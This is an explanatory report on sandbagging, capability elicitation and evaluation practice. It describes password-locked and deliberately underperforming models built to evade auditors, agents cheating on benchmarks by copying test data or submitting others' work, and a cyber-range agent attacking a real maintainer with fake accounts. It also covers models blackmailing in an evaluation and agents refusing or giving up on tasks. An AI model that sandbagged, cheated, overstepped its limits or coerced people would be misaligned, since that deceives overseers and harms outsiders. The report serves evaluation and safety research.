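Prompt optimizers, meta-agents and attacker models keep the candidates that raise the score, so they make progress only if some candidates do better than others. If the target model performs equally badly under every prompt and scaffold, these methods have no basis for choosing between them.

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test, whether deliberately or because of training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways it might arise. A model might underperform to look safe. A developer might cause it by accident, for instance by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only suppressing it. A malicious developer might train a model to fool its testers.

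### Why search gets stuck

Researchers study the problem with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes how to make one by fine-tuning a model on two sets of examples:

$$\{(x,\ y_{\text{weak}})\}\ \cup\ \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\ y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is a weak model's answer and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a strong model's answer. The default password, placed before and after the problem, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, which teaches the model to respond only to the correct one. Krasheninnikov (2024) explained in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the method, that the password could be anything.

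Suppose such a model solves 30 percent of a set of tasks without the password and 70 percent with it. An optimizer tries twenty prompts, and none of them affects the lock. One may look better by luck, but its score on held-out tasks will fall back to about 30 percent. A model that can solve only 30 percent would produce the same results, so the tester can't tell a hidden ability from a missing one.

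The optimizer is very unlikely to find the password by chance. An eight-word phrase made from 10,000 common words has $10^{32}$ possible versions. If only the exact phrase works, a prompt with seven of the eight words right scores no better than one with none right.

Prompting can sometimes recover a locked ability without the password, though. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a new kind of weakened model designed to be harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered it from the harder kind. This may be because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a working program takes many correct steps, so a prompt that only partly overcomes the lock is enough for the question but not for the program. Most serious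 dangerous-capability tests involve long tasks, so success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that prompting would be enough for those tests.

### An auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organization FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether people could identify such models without being told. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The blue team could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

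The table gives the blue team's overall confidence that each model was sandbagging, before and after it was able to fine-tune the models.

| Model | What the red team had made | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests by imitating Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
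| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Llama 3.1 8B, padded to look like a larger model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules may have encouraged extreme answers, since to win, the team's confidence that a model was sandbagging had to be at least 90 percent for every sandbagging model and at most 50 percent for every honest one. Even so, the team was seriously wrong about Cedar. After up to 160 hours of work, it reported Cedar was the only model it would deploy.

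Cedar, a model with 70 billion parameters, was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to match the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigns to each next word. Its mistakes therefore looked like those of an honest, weaker model. Yew, by contrast, was an honest small model, but the blue team found its ordinary failures suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

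Most of the blue team's early errors came from prompting. The team gave the models worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising improvements. Irrelevant prompts raised some honest models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. An automatic optimizer could have tried many more prompts, but the team had no reliable way to tell whether a gain came from undoing sandbagging or from ordinary elicitation.

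The next table sorts the main methods by the access they require. It includes results that Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Access | Sandbagging models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Text only | Missed Cedar, some suspicion of Oak | Many |
| Trying different prompts | Text only | Missed Cedar, raised Oak's score by 8 points | Many |
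| Deception probes | Internal activations | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak | Baobab and Maple |
| Adding noise to the weights | Weights | Small, inconsistent gains | Some |
| Fine-tuning on one example of the tested task | Fine-tuning | Recovered the ability of both | Some |
| Fine-tuning on a different task | Fine-tuning | Worked on Cedar, not on Oak | Some |
| Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing | Fine-tuning | No gain on either | None |

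A deception probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The blue team trained its probes on activations recorded while the model was told to be honest or dishonest. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

Fine-tuning on the tested task worked best. For each test, the blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solved a task that the original model struggled with. The team trained the tested model repeatedly on that transcript and kept the version that scored highest on the test. Cedar then did better than it had when given its password. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but after the game the same method raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

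Some of these gains do not come from undoing sandbagging. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking puzzles by only 13 points, so the training either taught Oak something or brought out ability that the password did not. Choosing the version with the best test score also inflates the gain, as choosing the best prompt does. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves in the example. Honest models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it.

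Such false alarms are a problem for someone trying to catch a deceptive model, but they matter less to someone measuring ability, who wants the best performance from honest models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune on the tested tasks to remove possible sandbagging, without waiting for a reliable way to detect it.

The study had only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate how often these methods work. In an earlier trial game, the red team used simpler models and made little effort to hide the sandbagging. The blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models from its transcripts, suspected the other, and accused none of the honest ones. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag as undetectably as Cedar without special training, though they can't rule it out.

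### Whether agents can do the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may be the most reliable remedy, but an outside tester with access to it still needs someone who can do it well. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can take over this work. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one H100 chip. The agent had to find or make the training data and choose the method itself. The study used seven benchmarks, ranging from mathematics to health advice, and four base models with up to 4 billion parameters each.

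The developers post-trained the same base models to make their own finished versions, which allows a rare direct comparison with the developers' staff. The scores below are weighted averages over the seven benchmarks. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the specialized system come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later paper that introduced that system.

| Who trained the model | Average score |
|---|---|
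| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| Nobody (base models with a few worked examples in the prompt) | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives the best agent a score of 27.9 instead of 23.2. Much of the early progress was modest elicitation, since a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the base models' score from 7.5 to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expected that teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers would make scores around 30 fairly easy to reach. GPT-5.6 Sol and TrainExplorer have gone further but are still well behind the developers.

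Developers can use thousands of chip hours, while the agents had ten. But the agents could train for a single benchmark, whereas developers want a model that is good at many things. This let agents win on narrow tasks. For example, one trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on a test of function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version.

Human expertise also improved the automated systems. TrainExplorer's designers gave their agents a library of more than 300 papers on training, which the system uses to plan its strategies. On the smallest base model, removing this planning step lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5. GPT-5.4 scored 19.0 in OpenAI's Codex and 26.9 in AutoTrainess, a system that *TrainExplorer* describes as having human training expertise built into its interfaces. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several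 other systems that improve results by adding structure to the agent's work, for example by organizing its search for data.

The agents nearly always used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and rarely used reinforcement learning. This limits their results on PostTrainBench, but it would matter less for removing sandbagging, since one example was enough for Cedar and Oak. An agent could plausibly run that procedure today, though getting the example may be harder. The blue team took its examples from a stronger model, but a tester examining the most capable model available would have to find people who can do the task.

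Cheating would do more damage in a test for sandbagging than in ordinary benchmark work, because a score that rose after the agent trained on the answers would look just like the recovery of a hidden ability. Rank and colleagues used a judge model to audit the runs, and it raised 23 flags for training on test material or using a forbidden model. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to see. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. The tester therefore needs tasks that the agent can't find or reconstruct.

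### When elicitation can bound risk

Clymer's argument about human misusers, that capable testers can stand in for them, assumed that the model was not deliberately underperforming. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, his analysis for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, also covers models that might be. A developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely, or it can fine-tune the model and argue that this removed any sandbagging. The argument from fine-tuning rests on three claims:

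1. If the model sandbags on the test tasks, it also sandbags on the training tasks.
2. Sandbagging during training leads to a lower reward or a higher error.
3. Training removes behavior that it penalizes in this way.

Sandbagging seems less likely when a model's strengths and weaknesses look normal, with worse results on harder problems. Cedar and Yew show that this evidence can mislead in both directions, at least for models trained to imitate weaker ones. Clymer also thought that the models of early 2025 were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues cite experiments in which models recognized tests and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems, so Clymer's assumption needs rechecking for each new model.

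Clymer predicts that a model that sandbags on only a few tasks may stand out because of the gap in its abilities, while one that sandbags on many is more likely to lose the behavior through ordinary training. The auditing game partly supports this. Training Cedar on a single science question raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, and training on most other tasks also carried over. Oak sandbagged on only one test and attracted suspicion there, but all three honest models also attracted suspicion on other tests.

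Oak is also a counterexample to the first claim. Training it on reasoning or programming tasks didn't raise its hacking score, because it wasn't sandbagging on those tasks. Clymer gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split evenly between training and testing. If the model sandbags only on secret cooperation with other AI systems, and that task falls in the test half, training on the other half may leave the sandbagging in place. A random split protects against this only if there are many more tasks.

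The second claim depends on the quality of the examples or the scorer. If people can't perform a task as well as the model can, imitating them may hold the model back. Taylor and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's work could also disrupt its own way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but if the model never tries a successful strategy, there is nothing to reward, just as a prompt optimizer has nothing to select when a model is password-locked. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids successful strategies on purpose. Clymer suggests that a person could tell the model which strategy to try and check that it follows the instruction, but that person would again need to know what a good strategy looks like.

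The evidence for the third claim is encouraging, since one example recovered the hidden ability of both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. Clymer had argued that this should be easy because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn, and compared it to removing refusals, which takes a few examples. But Cedar and Oak are only stand-ins for models that might start to sandbag without being trained to. Both came from the same Llama model, and the red team trained them directly to underperform.

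None of the experiments tested a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own. Such a model might have to work out when and how to sandbag, and testers might notice this in its written reasoning. But the model might also adapt to the testers' methods, or it could perform well whenever it recognized that it was in training and sandbag the rest of the time.

Stand-ins have another limit, which Clymer calls an inaccessible ceiling. Researchers can use them to show that a method recovers a known ability, but not that nothing remains hidden. Training improved Oak's performance by much more than its password did, so even the people who built the lock may not have known the model's full ability.

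### What more search can fix

More search can help when at least some candidates change the target's behavior. It can fix badly worded prompts and missing tools, get past some refusals with an attacker model, and partly overcome some locks through prompting. It may also open locks tied to a detail that the search happens to vary. Oak performed well on the hacking puzzles when its tool descriptions used two-space indentation and badly when they used the usual four. A meta-agent that rewrote the tool descriptions might unlock Oak by accident, while an optimizer that changed only the wording of the instructions would not. Cedar's password consisted of reserved tokens that don't occur in normal text, and an outsider using an ordinary text interface might be unable to enter them.

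If performance stays low under every prompt and scaffold, the tester needs to fine-tune the model to check for hidden ability. The tester doesn't need the weights for this, because the developer could train the model on the tester's examples and let the tester use the result. The method that recovered Cedar's and Oak's abilities would work this way if the developer accepted examples of the dangerous task and let the tester train on them repeatedly. Probes and added noise require access to the activations or the weights, and they were less reliable in the auditing game.

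Fine-tuning access is not enough when nobody can supply a correct example or recognize a good answer, which may be the case for open-ended research. Training on easier tasks with known answers could still remove broad sandbagging like Cedar's, but a model that underperformed only on the research would go undetected.

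## What people still have to set up and check

The person who sets up an automated search chooses the scorer, the search tasks and the budget. They also decide when the search should stop and what the agents may access while they work. Afterwards, someone has to read enough transcripts to know whether the scores mean what they seem to mean.

### Three results from the same runs

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a scoring decision determining the result. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same scaffold. In one task, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions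 to uncover the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR (2026) calculated the horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

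METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which can understate ability because a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if the shortcut had been blocked. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

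The three figures lie so far apart because of how METR turns success rates into hours. It fits a curve that, in simplified form, gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. Solving for the horizon gives

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6 and a model succeeds on 40 percent of 16-hour tasks, which gives a horizon of about 8 hours. If counting the cheating runs as successes raises the success rate to 85 percent, the horizon becomes about 290 hours, more than 30 times as long. These numbers are invented, and a real fit would also change $\beta$, but they show how much the estimate can depend on the labels of some runs on long tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher estimates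 for GPT-5.6 Sol are extrapolations.

The choice of rule also affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR could not settle the question with its own test, so it looked at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and at the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

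METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. This matters for automated elicitation because the optimizer changes prompts and scaffolds. If a certain wording makes the target model cheat more, and the scorer doesn't detect the cheating, the optimizer will keep that wording.

### How search selects for errors in the scorer

Choosing the best of many candidates favors ones that scored well by luck. A held-out set corrects for this, but not for errors in the scorer, because the same scorer usually grades the held-out tasks.

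Let $v$ be a candidate's true success rate and $e$ the scorer's consistent error on that candidate. A judge model that likes confident answers, for instance, will overrate any prompt that makes the target sound confident. The optimizer sees only $m = v + e$. If $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, $e$ averages zero, and the candidates' average score is $\mu$, then the expected error for a candidate that scores $m$ is

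$$\mathbb{E}[e \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(m - \mu).$$

Suppose the candidates' true success rates average 40 percent, and both the true rates and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points across candidates. The highest-scoring of twenty candidates will then score about 53 percent, even with unlimited tasks. Half of the 13-point gain is scorer error, so its true rate is about 47 percent. Retesting it on new tasks with the same scorer would give about 53 percent again.

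A larger search is more likely to include a rare candidate that gets full marks by exploiting a fault in the scorer. If one candidate in a thousand does this, a search over 20 candidates has a 2 percent chance of including one, while a search over 2,000 has an 86 percent chance. The search then selects that candidate because of its score. A tester who runs a larger search therefore also needs a better scorer.

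Earlier experiments gave examples of this, such as the meta-agent that extracted benchmark answers through error messages and the judge models whose mistakes varied with the target. NIST, the US standards agency, expects cheating on agent benchmarks to become a larger threat if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat. A tester can regrade the winner with a scorer the optimizer never used and read the winner's transcripts. For both checks, the tester must know what a legitimate solution would look like.

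### Getting the optimizer to make an effort

The optimizer is also a model, and it can underperform for the same reasons as the target. An experiment from June 2026 tested how much of an optimizer's ability goes unused. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would get Claude Haiku 4.5 to produce poems a judge would like. The judge was another copy of Opus 4.6, whose preferences the optimizer could learn only by having poems graded. The optimizer could use up to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grades, decided how many to use at a time, and submitted a final prompt when it thought it was done. The researchers repeated this with five judges with different preferences.

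With larger budgets, the optimizer used more grades but a much smaller share of those available. The researchers tried to change this with two pieces of general advice and four changes to the scaffold. One piece of advice, the "learnability" prompt, said that the task could be learned, that near-perfect scores were possible, and that a score around 4 was far from the best. The other gave tips on method, such as comparing good and bad examples and testing very different ideas. The scaffold changes had mixed results at the largest budget.

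| Scaffold change | What happened |
|---|---|
| After each submission, tell the optimizer to work harder | In 13 of 15 runs it claimed to have run out of ideas, and on average these runs left over half the budget unspent |
| Withhold the final evaluation until it has spent 95 percent of the budget | It spent the grades on large batches of poems from prompts it had already tested |
| After each submission, hand over to a fresh agent with a summary and the files | Among the highest scores |
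| Condense the history every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

The advice and the handoff together roughly doubled the score at every budget. Adding the learnability prompt to a GPT-5.5 optimizer with 1,000 grades about tripled the score, from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale.

"Every budget" here refers to the number of grades, not the amount of computing. At 1,000 grades, the scaffolds that shortened the context used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the advice alone, so some of the gain came from extra computing. A tester looking for the best possible performance would gladly accept the extra computing, but would first have to notice that the optimizer was stopping early.

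Some of this advice looks reusable. None of it was specific to poetry, the prompts helped at several budgets and with models from two developers, and the handoff is code that anyone can copy. But the researchers tested only one kind of task, and they needed experiments to find out what worked. A scaffold with a manager agent directing others did not help, and neither did a long instruction to really try.

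The learnability prompt is harder to reuse because it says that a high score is possible. The researchers knew this was true of their task, but someone testing for a new dangerous capability doesn't know this, and a false assurance could waste the budget or push the model toward cheating. A tester could still use the prompt on practice tasks with known solutions to check whether the optimizer gives up too soon.

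Setting a budget therefore includes checking how the model spends it. After its runs, METR reviews whether the target model had enough tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the process. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then launch six runs for each task, about 1,000 in total. The runs should take only about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating.

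### Keeping the agents contained

Faulty tasks and open access can also cause harm outside the test. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

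That agent first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then concluded that the target system got software from the code-hosting site GitHub, and picked a real project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

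AISI's elicitation choices helped make this possible. It had given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, so the agents had not escaped from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests, to measure the models' underlying ability. Both choices were common practice.

Some prompts also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 runs with this error. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, but it doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

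The activity lasted from July 25 to 28. AISI's security staff noticed it through general security monitoring when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, and AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume. By then AISI had tightened internet controls, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. For an outside tester, poor containment can mean two months without results on the most dangerous capabilities.

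Developers have made similar mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations. The security company Irregular supplied the test environments, which should have been sealed, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed the same kind of failure in Irregular's tests of OpenAI models. After an initial scan, METR (2026) had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in its own evaluations. Testers need to know how to contain the models they test, but these cases give no sign that developers are much better at it.

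Automated search needs many runs, so a risk that seems small in one run can become large over a whole search. GEPA needed an average of 3,900 runs per benchmark with Qwen3 8B. Anthropic's three incidents amount to about one per 47,000 runs, and at that rate a search of 3,900 runs would have about an 8 percent chance of an incident. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and at that rate the same search would produce about 800 such runs. Neither rate would carry over directly to another environment. An optimizer that rewards any route to the goal could also favor agents that take unsanctioned actions.

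Better-behaved models still need containment. When Anthropic and AISI examined this behavior in October, both found far less of it in newer models. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models recognized the test. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) says the environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

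The tester still has to decide how much internet access to leave the agent. Cutting it off may lower the score, because the agent can't download tools that a real attacker would use. AISI had opened the connection partly to allow such downloads. A tester can supply the tools in advance or allow only certain sites, but has to know which tools or sites the task requires.

### Software that reads the transcripts

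Much of the checking described so far is reading, which models can do. The case for automating it is strong because no team can read everything. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a study in which agents built on nine models made 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking puzzles, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

The analysis found several causes of failure that the pass rates did not show. One agent refused to comply in 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30 percent. Several gave up easily, and around 30 percent of their messages claimed in effect that the task was unsolvable. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required one every turn. An optimizer working on these puzzles would have received only a low score in each case, which would not show whether to change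 the prompt, replace the scaffold or ask the provider to lift a filter.

AISI and Meridian Labs have since built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts. Each scanner is a program or model that looks for one thing, such as refusals or failed commands. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* describes a similar tool, Docent, which also looks for corrupted tasks and scaffold faults. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, has built similar tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

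People still decide what the scanner should look for. In an example from *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a model did unexpectedly badly on 40 professional-level hacking tasks. The researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and saw the agent decline important steps as too dangerous. They wrote a scanner that searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry." It found a few cases, but when they read its results by hand, they saw that models also refused in other words and concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner.

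Dubois and colleagues recommend reading certain transcripts first, such as quick successes on tasks that should take many steps, runs that hit a limit, and failures by models that solved harder tasks. Quick successes may come from a shortcut, and the other two may come from a fault in the setup. In one earlier benchmark, researchers discovered only later that error messages contained a file path with the word "benchmark," which revealed to the model that it was in a test. To spot such a clue, a person needs some idea of how the model might use it.

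People then have to check the scanner. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends comparing a sample of the scanner's results with the correct answers, and using several human annotators when the question is subjective. A small sample gives only limited assurance. Suppose a scanner flags nothing in AISI's 6,390 transcripts, and a person reads 100 at random and also finds nothing. The true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or about 190 transcripts, at 95 percent confidence, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A tester looking for something as serious as an attack on a real organization would want a far more sensitive check.

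After the July incident, AISI combined automated scanning with manual analysis by experts. METR uses a similar process to check for cheating. Models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people decide how to score them. In both cases, software narrows down what people have to read, and people make the final decision.

### What Prism did without help

Prism automates more of the work. It runs on Claude Code and divides the investigation among four agents.

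1. The Orchestrator states a hypothesis and competing explanations.
2. The Explorer reads the evaluation's code and suggests small changes that would test the hypothesis, along with possible confounds.
3. The Executor runs the evaluation with each change.
4. The Analyst compares the transcripts, and the Orchestrator uses the results to choose the next hypothesis.

Thomson tried it on Agentic Misalignment, an evaluation that measures how often the target model blackmails an executive. The target acts as a company's AI system and learns from emails that the executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Prism removed sentences that encouraged the target to work independently, and also ran a placebo version that replaced them with neutral sentences of the same length.

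In the second round, the Analyst's scanner indicated that removing the sentences had reduced GPT-4.1's use of the affair as leverage from 85 to 62.5 percent. But a separate check of 25 transcripts from each version found leverage in all 50, including veiled threats that the scanner had missed. Direct threats did seem less common without the sentences, falling from 80 to 56 percent in this small sample, and Prism designed the third round to test that change.

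The investigation found that the evaluation's scorers counted blackmail only if the target mentioned the affair directly in an email to the executive. They missed it when GPT-4.1 asked a trusted colleague to apply the pressure instead. A prompt optimizer using these scorers to reduce blackmail could have selected prompts that only made the blackmail indirect.

This is good evidence that software can check a scorer. The instructions did not mention the scorers, and Prism also found an error in its own scanner. No person sent a message between the first prompt and the end of the investigation.

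However, that first prompt contained several expert decisions. A person chose the evaluation and the general question, asked for three features with three to five rounds on each, and picked GPT-4.1 because it blackmailed in about 70 percent of runs, which left room for the rate to rise or fall. They also warned in the prompt that many Anthropic models never blackmail in this evaluation, and suggested a quick trial to find a useful second model. Thomson had also chosen Prism's built-in rules and reference material.

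This is only one case, reported by the tool's developer, and Thomson did not compare Prism with a human reviewer. It is also unclear how well Prism would work on long cyber tasks, where each repetition costs much more than a single reply to a set of emails. When an evaluation is cheap to repeat, an outside tester can probably automate much of the search for faults, as long as someone asks a sensible question and confirms what the system finds.

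### Which of this skill outsiders can learn

Most of the skill described here is general engineering and experimental method. A tester can build a scorer that an agent can't tamper with, check that a task has a solution, limit network access and validate a scanner without knowing how the developer trained the model. All of these can be practiced on open-weight models.

Public bodies are also writing this knowledge down. AISI has released an Engineering Playbook, and the NAAIMES network has completed its first best-practice document, as AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced. In November 2026, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers permissions, short-lived credentials and emergency shutdown for high-risk tests. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.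 The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes similar advice from three US agencies, including a strict list of allowed network connections and tests of the monitoring. A new team would still need time and staff to follow these recommendations.

Developers can also give testers access that no manual can replace. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a version of the model it called "railfree," and a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. AISI could have the cyber classifiers switched off only because it was a trusted testing partner. Without this access, an outside tester with excellent scorers and containment may still find that the model refuses the task or that a filter stops it, and may be unable to see the reasoning behind a suspicious success.

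## What developers know and control

A tester may have all the skills described so far and still get less from a model than its developer does. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this insider gap. But developers release the scaffolds they build for their own models, and outsiders can compare those with general-purpose ones.

### METR's scaffolds and the developers' own

METR measures most time horizons in two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Some people doubted METR's results because Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are much more heavily engineered than these scaffolds and are optimized for their developers' models.

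In February 2026, METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It used a bootstrap, recalculating the time horizons many times on randomly resampled data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, so the results favored neither. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which is weak evidence that Triframe is better. By the usual standard, the difference would be statistically significant only if that share were below 2.5 percent or above 97.5 percent.

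METR also checked whether it had set up the developers' scaffolds badly. It read transcripts from tasks where those scaffolds had done much worse than METR's own, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs and screened all runs for cheating. The limit was 8 million tokens per attempt for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Claude Code's results had not clearly leveled off at 8 million, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

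Some of the failures came from behaviors that suit a product with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

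METR thinks a few changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve its Claude Code and Codex setups. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might do better in Codex, though METR doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. An earlier result makes a large advantage for Codex look less likely. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of under an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's main scaffold. The Codex figure was preliminary and came from a somewhat different set of tasks.

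For these models and tasks, METR, an outside team, got about as much from general scaffolds as from the developers' own products. But METR has years of experience with elicitation, and its preliminary measurements suggest that it had matched each model with the better of its two scaffolds. A less experienced team might have done worse. The comparison also leaves out any unreleased tools that the developers' staff use.

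### One model with and without its memory

A much larger gap appeared in September 2026, when the nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features the developer designed to manage long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the benchmark's semi-private games.

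| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |

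Astra's best score rose from 62.7 percent in the Standard harness to 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard one. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper at every level of reasoning effort.

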